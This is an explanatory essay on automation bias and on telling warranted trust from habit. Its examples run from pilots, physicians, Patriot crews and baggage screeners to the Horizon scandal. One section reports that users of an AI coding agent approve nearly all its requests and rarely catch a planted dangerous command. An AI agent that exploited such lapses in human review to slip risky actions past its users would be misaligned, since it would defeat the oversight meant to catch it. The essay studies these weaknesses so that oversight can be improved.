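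Eye movements offer some support for this account. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found that people who trusted an automated monitoring system more for its performance looked at its task less often. It found no such link for trust based on the system's process or purpose. People may have good reason to look away from a system that has performed well. But the finding is a correlation, and the influence could also run the other way, because people who look less see fewer errors and may therefore trust the system more.

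### When the skill to check fades

An operator who has stopped checking can start again only if she still knows how. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of work with the US Army's Patriot air-defence system. He writes that operators who get less hands-on practice may lose basic proficiency, and that this has become a significant problem among pilots who rely too much on automated flight controls. Simulators help only partly, because the extreme situations in which operators most need their skills are the hardest to train for.

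The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 is a well-known but unclear example. Inconsistent speed readings led the autopilot to switch off, and the crew then stalled the aircraft. As Kahn and colleagues recount, the crash raised concern that protective automation had eroded pilots' skills by sparing them practice. But the flight system also gave the crew so many alerts at once that they struggled to understand what was happening, and even well-practised pilots might have struggled too.

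Some evidence suggests that doctors lose skill after they start working with AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find polyps in the bowel. They looked only at examinations performed without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or workloads in the two periods could explain part of the drop.

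Skill also affects whether a check is worth making. With the earlier figures, an operator who catches 60% of errors should check when the error rate is above 0.5%. If her skill fades and she catches only 30%, the threshold rises to 1%. Each check is now less valuable, so under the rule she should check less often, even though the hospital now depends more on the system. Following the rule case by case can therefore weaken the skill that makes checking useful, unless someone also counts practice as a benefit of checking.

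### Students who doubted an aid and relied on it anyway

A study by the psychologist Linda Skitka suggests that people can stop checking a system without thinking it is better than it is. *Automation*, her report to NASA, describes how 80 undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

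Half of the students also had an automated aid, which announced events and told them how to respond. Of the 100 events, it handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and other instruments were always right. The students could therefore have caught every error by glancing at the instruments.

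| What the aid did | Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

(The students without an aid saw the same events with no prompts. Their figure for the third row follows from their other scores. In the second row, any response counted as noticing the event.)

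Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and 23.1% followed all six. These counts do not show whether the students failed to look at the instruments or looked and believed the aid instead.

Despite these errors, the aid helped the students overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled well and about six fewer on the others, for a net gain of five. But their average score of 88.67 was barely above the 88 they would have scored by always following the aid without checking the gauges. They could have scored 100 by using the aid and also watching the gauges.

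After the flights, Skitka asked the students how reliable the aid had been. It had announced 94% of events, and about 94% of its instructions were correct. Although the students had relied on the aid too much, they underestimated both figures, guessing 81% and 82% on average.

Telling the students the aid's true miss rate would probably not have helped and might have made things worse. A student who thinks the aid misses nearly one event in five has a stronger reason to watch the gauges than one who knows it misses six in 100. The trouble may be that students don't recall a belief about the aid's average performance at the moment they need to check, since nothing on the screen prompts them to when the aid is silent.

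The students with the aid were no better at the joystick task and found the experiment just as difficult, which suggests that they weren't saving their effort for the joystick. However, they gave their estimates only at the end, so they may have trusted the aid more while they were flying and marked it down once the questionnaire made them think about its errors. They were also earning course credit and had nothing to lose from a missed gauge, so whether their reliance was irrational depends on what a little more attention was worth to them.

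### Pilots and physicians with the evidence in front of them

Professionals with far more training have made similar errors. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) gave airline crews in a flight simulator conflicting signs of an engine fire. Some crews had an electronic checklist that automatically sensed the aircraft's state and suggested shutting down engine 1. But the ordinary instruments indicated that engine 1 was recovering and that engine 2 had worse damage. Of the crews with this checklist, 75% shut down engine 1, compared with 25% of those with a paper checklist.

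Crews with the automated checklist also discussed less information before they decided. This fits the idea that automation can cut short the search for evidence, so that the crew never weighs the instruments against the checklist.

Physicians can fail to correct a system even when they see the evidence patient by patient. In two experiments by Vinas and colleagues, 223 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were worthless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

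In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. The physicians treated 89% of the patients labeled "high" and 56% of those labeled "low". They then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but their average ratings were 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group.

Part of the explanation may be that following the labels made them look accurate. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high" patients would recover and about 14 of the 30 "low" ones, because more of the "high" patients got the drug. To detect this, a physician would have to compare "high" and "low" patients separately among the treated and the untreated. But because physicians relied on the labels, the average physician left only about three "high" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison.

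In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "high" group and 37% of the "low" group. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, though the correct rating was zero for both. Because they treated about twice as many "high" patients, they also saw about twice as many recoveries after treatment in that group, which could easily make the drug seem effective.

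Vinas and colleagues asked only the physicians in the first experiment how reliable the AI had been. The average answer was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable", although the labels carried no information. These physicians overrated the system, whereas Skitka's students underrated theirs. In both groups, opinion of the system was a poor guide to behaviour. A physician's rating of the AI did not predict how often she gave the drug or how far she followed the labels.

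The physicians may also have been behaving as they should in a real clinic. They knew nothing about the invented disease, nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental, and most doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. That is a fair defence of their first few decisions, but a weaker one of their final ratings of the drug, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

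### Patriot crews who learned to trust the system

The operators in these experiments had little time to form habits. In the US Army, the habit of not checking was partly policy. A Patriot battery tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can shoot them down. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

Early studies of Patriot, which Hawley worked on, supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. Engineers had adapted its logic from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where it is much easier to misidentify something.

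In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to manage each step. The Army considered the results a triumph, and Hawley writes that self-congratulation led to complacency. Outside scientists disputed how many missiles Patriot had stopped, so even the record behind this trust was uncertain. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

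In the Iraq war of 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The system classified the first, a British Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The crew fired on it in self-defence.

After that, commanders wanted a second check before anything fired, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion, meaning only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor had no ballistic missile to find, and it homed in on a US Navy F-18.

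*Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), also by Hawley, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that war, nine of them successful. The two errors make up 18% of the engagements, but this is not the rate at which Patriot misclassified aircraft, because it excludes the aircraft that the system correctly left alone. As with the screening test, false alarms can make up a large share of all alarms when real threats are rare.

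An Army board of inquiry criticised the crews' training for emphasising rote drills over critical thinking. Hawley thinks the crews did what the Army had taught them to do, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Kahn and colleagues add that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the wrong target. Requiring a human to approve each shot gave little protection when that person had learned to agree with the system.

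Hawley is not a neutral witness, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 without success. The Tornado case fits his account of crews who trusted the system too readily, but by the time of the F-18, commanders already distrusted the system enough to add a safeguard. The safeguard failed because the officer did not know, or forgot, that the batteries were in automatic mode. More suspicion of the radar might have helped him, but so would a better understanding of what his order would do.

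The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a target. Trainees now practise handling incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was still too short for such a complex job, and that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially in situations operators had not trained for.

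The US Navy's Aegis system can also launch defensive missiles without human input, but the Navy organises its crews differently, as Kahn and colleagues describe. Several qualified sailors help identify a radar track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warns them that the equipment for telling friend from enemy may be malfunctioning.

This did not prevent a worse disaster in 1988, when the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the plane as a civilian aircraft that was climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time and expected an attack, reported a military aircraft that was descending.

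The contrast shows that organisations can use similar automation in very different ways, but not which way is safer. The incidents are too few to compare and happened in different wars. The manual dates from three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it doesn't prove what that crew had learned. The disaster does show that teaching operators to favour their own judgement is not the same as teaching them to check. The crew needed to compare their picture of the aircraft with the one Aegis gave them, just as the Patriot crews needed to compare the system's classification with other evidence.

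### Programmers who stop approving each action

Many more people face the same problem with AI agents that write software. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. When Anthropic studied its use in early 2026, users had to approve each action by default but could choose to approve everything automatically.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users did this in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops.)

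Anthropic thinks experienced users still supervise the agent, but they do it by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This could be a sensible response to a better system. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Many of the agent's mistakes are also easy to undo, so it is often fine to find them afterwards.

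The same figures are compatible with users checking less carefully. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she approves everything in advance, interrupting is her main remaining way to intervene. She could therefore interrupt more often even while paying much less attention overall. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarizes the data as showing that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interrupting.

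A later study measured more directly how well people check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show that users are careless. But Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

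The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The long run of harmless requests may have worn down their attention. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

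The testers were also not working on their own projects, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Anthropic had an interest in the result too, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing human approval with an automated check as the default. Still, the testers caught only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, and even if people caught three times as many when their own files were at risk, they would miss more than half.

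Users seem to pay more attention when the agent asks them something worth thinking about. The same users who accept nearly every command reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, though some of those rejections are probably matters of taste rather than errors caught.

Both readings may therefore be partly right. Users may have stopped paying attention to individual commands while continuing to judge plans and watch for trouble. Whether that is enough depends on what the agent can do before they notice a problem. In Anthropic's data from software that other companies had built on its models, about 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions will take about four irreversible ones, and a user who steps in only after something has gone wrong will be too late to stop them.

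## How to tell warranted trust from habitual trust

A programmer who approves an agent's commands without reading them may have good grounds for trusting the agent, or she may only be approving them out of habit. Her approvals look the same in both cases, so to tell them apart we have to know what caused her trust and what would change it.

### Trust that the system's quality causes

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) call a person's trust in an AI model warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes that trust, so that making the model better or worse could change it. They add that people always trust a model to do something in particular, which the paper calls a contract. For example, a radiologist may trust an AI reader both to find tumours and to keep patients' data private, and her trust may be warranted for one but not the other.

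In one example, a user trusts a model because it has a polished interface. A company with a large budget can often afford both a good interface and a good model, so her trust will often turn out to be right. But if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same, she would trust it as much as before, so her trust is unwarranted even while the model works well.

Jacovi and colleagues propose an experiment to estimate how much of people's trust in a model is warranted. Researchers would measure that trust, change the model, for instance by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right, and then measure trust again. The more the trust changes, the more of it is warranted.

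There is little evidence of this kind about people at work. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 papers on adjusting trust to a system's abilities and found laboratory and online studies but no field studies. They also treat "calibrated" and "warranted" as equivalent in their definitions, although the user with the polished interface can have calibrated trust that is not warranted.

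Taken literally, the causal definition is too easy to meet, because almost all trust would change if the system became bad enough. Almost any radiologist, for example, would lose trust in an AI reader that tagged every obvious tumour as normal. It is more useful to treat warrant as a matter of degree and ask how much worse the system would have to get, and for how long, before she relied on it less.

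### Three tests

A hospital can't usually make a working system worse to see how its staff react, so it needs other evidence too. The causal definition suggests three questions about an operator:

- *The change test:* would she rely on the system less if it got worse?
- *The contrast test:* does she rely on it more where it is strong than where it is weak?
- *The grounds test:* can she, or someone she has reason to believe, say why the system deserves her trust?

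The change test applies the causal definition to behaviour. The contrast test uses differences that already exist, because trust that depends on the system's quality should vary between kinds of case as well as over time. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions no better than chance overall, but does better on some kinds of case than on others. A user who knows the pattern has good reason to trust the model on the cases it tends to get right.

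An operator can pass the contrast test for the wrong reason. A radiologist may reread poor-quality images because she finds them difficult, while the system is weak on images with implants, which she finds easy. The test therefore has to use cases that are hard for the system.

The grounds test checks for a way the system's quality could have influenced the operator. It is the easiest test to run but the least reliable, because people can name good grounds that have little effect on what they do. Clinicians say they care about performance, yet in Ríos-Díaz's vignettes a familiar interface affected their trust far more than stated accuracy did. The test can also wrongly reject sound trust, because an operator with years of feedback may have learned when to doubt a machine without being able to explain how she knows.

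### Planting errors to see who catches them

Airports test whether baggage screeners are still looking for rare threats. Software adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, she checks the bag's X-ray again without the planted image. If it wasn't, staff examine the bag itself.

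Real bombs are so rare that screeners would get almost no feedback without planted threats, and people are worse at spotting things they seldom see. Under European rules, screeners at many airports who find too few planted threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to the job, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022).

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined whether airport screeners' scores on planted threats predict how well they find real objects. They compared records of about 1.2 million planted threats, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests. Those who scored one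 standard deviation higher on planted threats had nearly 50% higher odds of finding it.

Screeners' scores on planted threats overstate how well they would detect a real attack. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, used images from an airport where screeners found 88% of planted threats. Some planted objects lie at an odd angle to everything around them, which makes them easier to spot, but the researchers estimated that this raised the detection rate by only about one percentage point. Leaving out simple bags had a larger effect, lowering the rate by about ten points, and a terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag.

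The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study searched the bags themselves, without automated explosives detection. To use the method on an AI reader, a hospital could put false "normal" tags on old images with known tumours and mix them into the day's work. If a radiologist reads 100 tagged examinations a day and 0.3% of the tags are wrong, they see a wrong tag about once every three days, and it may take years for anyone to discover the error. With three planted errors a day, the hospital would have 100 results in about seven weeks. Buser and colleagues needed about that many per screener for a rough comparison between people, and on average about twice as many for decisions with consequences for an individual.

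Planting errors at a steady rate measures how many the radiologist catches. For the change test, the hospital would have to vary the rate, for example by planting more errors among the images from one machine for a few weeks, and see whether she begins to reread those images more carefully. She should if her trust is warranted, but if she never rereads anything, she will not notice the increase.

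A low score doesn't by itself show that trust has become habitual, because tired people miss things too. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which, under a high workload, the share of planted threats that screeners found dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster as the shift went on. A decline within a single shift probably reflects a change in attention more than a change in trust.

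Planting three errors a day would also raise the rate of wrong tags that the radiologist sees from 0.3% to about 3%, giving her reason to trust the tag less than its accuracy warrants. The hospital can correct this by telling her how many errors it plants, but not where. Operators may also come to regard every error as a test. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only see planted threats may assume that a bag is safe once the system tells them that it contains no planted image.

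### Four operators

Suppose an operator never checks a system that happens to be right 99.9% of the time. With the earlier costs, each check would be worth 6 and cost 30, so someone who knew the error rate would not check either. This operator's trust is calibrated, but she fails all three tests. She doesn't know the error rate, and she would still never check if the system were wrong in one case out of 50, when each check would be worth 120.

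Counting an operator's checks would not reveal whether she trusts the system out of habit, because a colleague who has read the test results makes no checks either. The two would behave differently if the manufacturer announced that the system had started to fail on certain images. The colleague would start checking those images, since the announcement contradicts the reason for not checking, while the habitual operator would carry on as before because she never had such a reason.

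A new nurse relies on a tool that calculates drug doses because her hospital validated it. She has seen no evidence herself, but Jacovi and colleagues accept an expert's evaluation as a source of warranted trust. They leave open what makes an expert worth believing. A hospital, like a colleague who recommends a tool, is worth believing if it would have rejected a worse one, because the tool's quality then affects the nurse's trust through the hospital's decision.

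If the hospital approved the tool only because it came free with other software, the new nurse's trust is unwarranted, even though she thinks and behaves as she would if the hospital had tested it. That judgement is about how her trust came about, not about her conduct, since a new nurse can reasonably assume that her hospital tests what it approves. She can pass the contrast test only if the hospital also tells her the tool's limits, for example that nobody has tested it on children.

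The third operator is a reviewer who checks every output and always ends up agreeing. The system may have been right each time. If it is wrong in 0.3% of cases and she catches 60% of the errors, there is a 17% chance that she will find nothing to reject in 1,000 cases. In 5,000 cases, the chance is about one in 8,000. If she has still rejected nothing by then, either the system makes fewer errors than estimated or she catches a smaller share of them.

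Planting errors in the system's output would show whether a reviewer is really checking it much sooner than waiting for the system to make its own. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would miss ten in a row less than once in 9,000 attempts. If she does miss all ten, her checking has become routine. It takes as long as real checking, but she relies on the system whether or not it is right.

Finally, an expert who has used a system for years and learned where it fails may not know that the manufacturer replaced the software overnight. She relies on it as before, but her excellent evidence is about the old version. Jacovi and colleagues quote Robert Hoffman, who wrote that when his word processor has an upgrade, "the trusting of many of the functions becomes tentative and skeptical". The expert would react the same way if she knew about the change.

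The operator's reliance that morning is reasonable, but her trust in the new version is not yet warranted, because nothing about that version has influenced her trust. It can become warranted again if she still checks the system often enough to notice a difference. Asking why she trusts the system would reveal the problem only if she were also asked which version her reasons apply to. Manufacturers could avoid most of this trouble by announcing their updates.

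### When rare checking is the best policy

Neville Moray, who supervised Lee's experiments on the simulated plant, argued that rarely checking a reliable system may be the best policy rather than a bad habit. He said that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often she should check.

Suppose an AI reader normally makes no errors, but occasionally a fault makes it wrong in 3% of cases. The operator checks a random share *s* of cases, and once she catches an error she checks everything until someone repairs the fault. At the earlier costs, routine checking costs 30*s* per case. If a check catches 60% of errors, she takes an average of 1/(*s* × 0.03 × 0.6) cases to catch one after a fault occurs. Each case she leaves unchecked in that time loses 150 on average, because a check would have cost 30 and saved 180.

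If a fault occurs once in *N* cases, the total cost is lowest when *s*, the share of cases the operator checks, is about the square root of 278/*N*. For one fault in 100,000 cases, she should check about one case in 19, at a total cost of about 3 per case, compared with 30 for checking every case. For one fault in a million cases, she should check one in 60.

An operator who follows the best policy still misses many errors. If she checks one case in 19, she will miss about 30 errors on average before she catches one. An investigator who looked only at those 30 cases would probably conclude, wrongly, that she was complacent. However, the best share of cases to check is never zero in this example, so Moray's point does not excuse someone who has stopped checking, unless somebody else is checking. Moray's point also assumes that someone can estimate how often faults occur, which is hard for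 a new system.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen defends habit on different grounds in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022). He argues that to trust something is to stop questioning it, and that people need to do this because their minds are limited. A radiologist who wondered before every image whether the screen was showing the right patient would never finish her list. Hoffman's term "default trust" suits this kind of reliance, in which people trust unless they have a reason to doubt.

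Nguyen is surely right that people must leave most things unquestioned, but that doesn't settle which things the radiologist should leave unquestioned. She can stop questioning the screen and still question the tag on poor images. If anything, not questioning the screen leaves her more attention for the tag.

### The case against following the system

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, think that habits of reliance can be a moral failure when the stakes are high. They distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, an operator follows the system without checking available evidence that contradicts it, which they regard as a kind of negligence. In the strong form, the operator has seen that evidence and follows the system anyway, which they call deference.

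They count evidence as accessible only if someone trained for the job could recognise it as contrary and get at it without unreasonable effort, so an operator with an impossible workload is not biased in their sense. They also accept that deference can be rational when a system clearly outperforms people on a task that people cannot verify, or cannot verify in a reasonable time.

This leaves a real disagreement with Moray about an operator who could look at the evidence but usually doesn't because looking isn't worth the effort. On the account of negligence, whether she is negligent depends on how much care the situation reasonably demands. If an error could kill someone, *L* is very large and she should check often on both views. At lower stakes, an operator who checks one case in 19 for good reason has taken care, even if the evidence she needed was in one of the other 18.

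Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025) for the strong form. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, with and without advice from an AI. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, they dropped their own assessment for the AI's contradictory one. The change improved the result 29 times and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one 38 times.

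Jovchevski and colleagues argue that experts who follow a system can be biased even when they are unsure of their own estimates. A sceptic could object that such experts were right to listen to a system they had reason to think was better. They reply with the example of a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant creditworthy, while a scoring system labels her high-risk. He follows the system because it has generally been accurate, although he knows that its data include too few people with irregular incomes like hers. If the decision turns out to be wrong, they say, it was biased even though he was unsure of his own judgment.

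The loan officer fails the contrast test because he knows where the system is weak and trusts it there as much as anywhere else. That trust would be a mistake, and his decision biased, even if the applicant later defaulted. The pathologists are harder to judge because the counts don't show that they could have told the 38 bad changes from the 29 good ones. Changing their minds made their results slightly worse overall, which suggests that they trusted the AI a little too much, but it doesn't show that any particular change was unreasonable.

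Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) asked people to decide whether to cooperate with another player after seeing that player's past choices. Among participants who had judged the other player very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice. When they were advised to cooperate and the advice was labelled as coming from an AI, 44% did, while advice from an expert had no significant effect. The AI label affected people's trust, much as a polished interface can, although they couldn't tell from it how good this particular advice was.

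Jovchevski and colleagues accept that an operator may keep trusting a system after some errors, but they object when she keeps deferring to it as contrary evidence accumulates, because this suggests that she has stopped revising her beliefs. On this point they agree with the causal definition. Habit is a fault when it prevents trust from changing, and the trust of an operator who rarely checks the system may still be able to change.

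### Habits that someone else watches

An operator might also leave the monitoring to someone else. Suppose a radiologist never questions the AI's tag, but a colleague reviews a random sample of tagged images every week. If the colleague finds too many errors, the hospital switches the tag off. The radiologist's reliance passes the change test because it would end if the system got worse. Her own attitude might not change, so strictly speaking the arrangement justifies her reliance without making her trust warranted.

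When the colleague can only send a warning, the radiologist's habit is warranted if she would read the warning and act on it. She can then go months without thinking about the tag, much as Nguyen describes, and her trust will still depend on how well the system works. If she would ignore the warning, the weekly review doesn't help her patients.

A monitor also protects only against the changes it can detect. The London team were tracking their system's recall rate, so they noticed that it was recalling too many women. The recall rate would not have revealed a rise in missed tumours if the system had kept recalling the same share of women. This kind of monitoring would give a radiologist good grounds for trusting the system not to recall too many women, but not for trusting it to find cancer.

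The hospital can check whether radiologists heed its warnings by timing how long they spend on tagged examinations. If it announces a fault in the tags on one machine's images and the reading times for those images stay the same, the radiologists' trust is probably habitual, however good the monitoring is.

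## Why answering for the outcome limits trust

A hospital can monitor an AI system that reads scans so well that its radiologists rarely need to question it, but a radiologist still signs each report. If she misses a tumour, the patient, the hospital or a court may ask her, not the software, to explain. Her responsibility gives rise to an argument against full trust that does not depend on how often the system is wrong.

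### Who answered for a fatal crash

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. US accident investigators found that she had been watching a television show on her phone, and that Uber had done too little to make sure she was supervising the car. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, recounts the case in its 2025 paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*.

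The question of who was responsible for the death can mean four different things.

*Causal responsibility* means having contributed to an outcome. The driver contributed by not watching the road. The software contributed too, because it detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the crash but never identified her as one.

*Accountability*, the duty to explain one's actions and face any consequences, fell on both the driver and Uber. The software could not explain its actions, and no penalty could harm it.

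*Legal liability* means that the law can punish someone or make them pay. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber.

*Blame* is the judgement that someone acted wrongly, and it can differ from legal liability. A person may blame Uber for leaving one driver to watch a car in which she rarely had to intervene, although no court convicted the company. Conversely, the law can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer took every reasonable care.

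### The argument from accountability

The argument uses "answers for" in the sense of accountability:

1. The operator answers for the outcome.
2. The system cannot answer for anything.
3. Whoever answers for a decision has reason to keep the means of judging it.
4. So the operator has reason to withhold full trust, however reliable the system is.

A radiologist's means of judging a decision include access to the images, the skill to read them and the authority to overrule the software.

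This argument holds even if a system's test results are perfect. Suppose a credit-scoring system has been right in each of a million test cases, and it recommends that a loan officer refuse an applicant, who asks why. If the officer replies that the system is never wrong, she learns that the refusal is probably correct, but not whether the bank has her income right or what she could change before applying again. The officer owes her an explanation even though the decision was correct, and to give her one he needs some way to judge the case.

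The argument is weaker when people ask only whether the operator took reasonable care. A radiologist who passed a wrongly tagged examination might say that the tag was very rarely wrong and rereading every tagged examination would have taken time from patients who needed it more. A hospital could reasonably accept that explanation, even though she can give it without having looked closely at the image. Here accountability means she personally has more to lose from an error, which the checking rule already takes into account, but it doesn't give her a separate reason to distrust the system.

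Under the third premise, the operator must keep the means of judging a decision but need not use them every time. The loan officer can accept thousands of scores without opening the files, as long as he can open one when an applicant objects. The argument rules out full trust because someone who trusts a system fully is not ready to check a decision even when someone objects to it.

### Answering without control

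The first premise can be true even when making the operator answer for the outcome is unfair. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can hold someone responsible for an accident when that person had little control over the automated system involved. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

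One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The plant shut itself down and a relief valve then opened, both as designed, but the valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. Backup pipes could not replace the water because someone had left their valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room indicated this.

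The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor core, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Thinking there was too much water in the system, they shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. The presidential commission that investigated it described problems throughout the plant's organisation but wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish points out that the managers were human too. They had known for weeks that the pipe kept clogging but chose not to shut the reactor down, and they told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money.

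Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but claims that they took more of the blame than their control over events warranted. This is hard to measure, but a rough test is whether other trained operators would have done the same with the same displays. At Three Mile Island, many probably would have. The Uber driver's case is less clear. She could have looked up from her phone, but few people can watch a road for hours with almost nothing to do. Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they show that moral crumple zones exist but not how common they are.

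Three Mile Island also complicates the argument from accountability. The operators did not fully trust the automation, and they were wrong to override it. They had the authority to judge but lacked the information they needed, and withholding trust is of little use to an operator who cannot tell when the system is wrong.

### The Post Office and its accounting software

Sub-postmasters run local Post Office branches in Britain, and their contracts made them answer for money missing from their accounts. From 1999, the Post Office's Horizon software calculated how much each branch should have. When Horizon showed a shortfall that did not exist, the sub-postmaster had to pay it or risk prosecution. Courts reportedly convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, and Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024, according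 to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

Many sub-postmasters suspected the Horizon software, but this did not protect them, because they had to use it and could not reject its figures. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that they were not IT experts and lacked the forensic accounting skills to locate its faults. They therefore had good reason to want a way to judge the system, but nobody gave them one.

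The courts relied on Horizon too, and English law encouraged them to. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes how the law changed. A 1984 Act required anyone using a computer's records as evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this requirement. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was not.

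The barrister Stephen Mason writes in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that in principle a defendant needs little evidence to do this. But *The Data Bill*, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, argues that a defendant is unlikely to have the necessary evidence without access to the system.

Under the presumption, courts in effect do not check computer evidence unless someone gives them a reason to. This saves a great deal of effort, because computer evidence appears in huge numbers of routine prosecutions, including driving offences, and most of it is probably sound. But in the Horizon cases the sub-postmasters had to give the reason, and they had almost no chance of finding a fault, even though they risked prison if it went undetected. The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself and could have investigated Horizon's faults, but no one there would go to prison because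 of an undetected fault.

The government asked for evidence on the presumption in early 2025 and suggested that any reform should cover what software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not what a device merely records, such as photographs and text messages. In September 2026 the government was still promising a response "in due course" on its web page.

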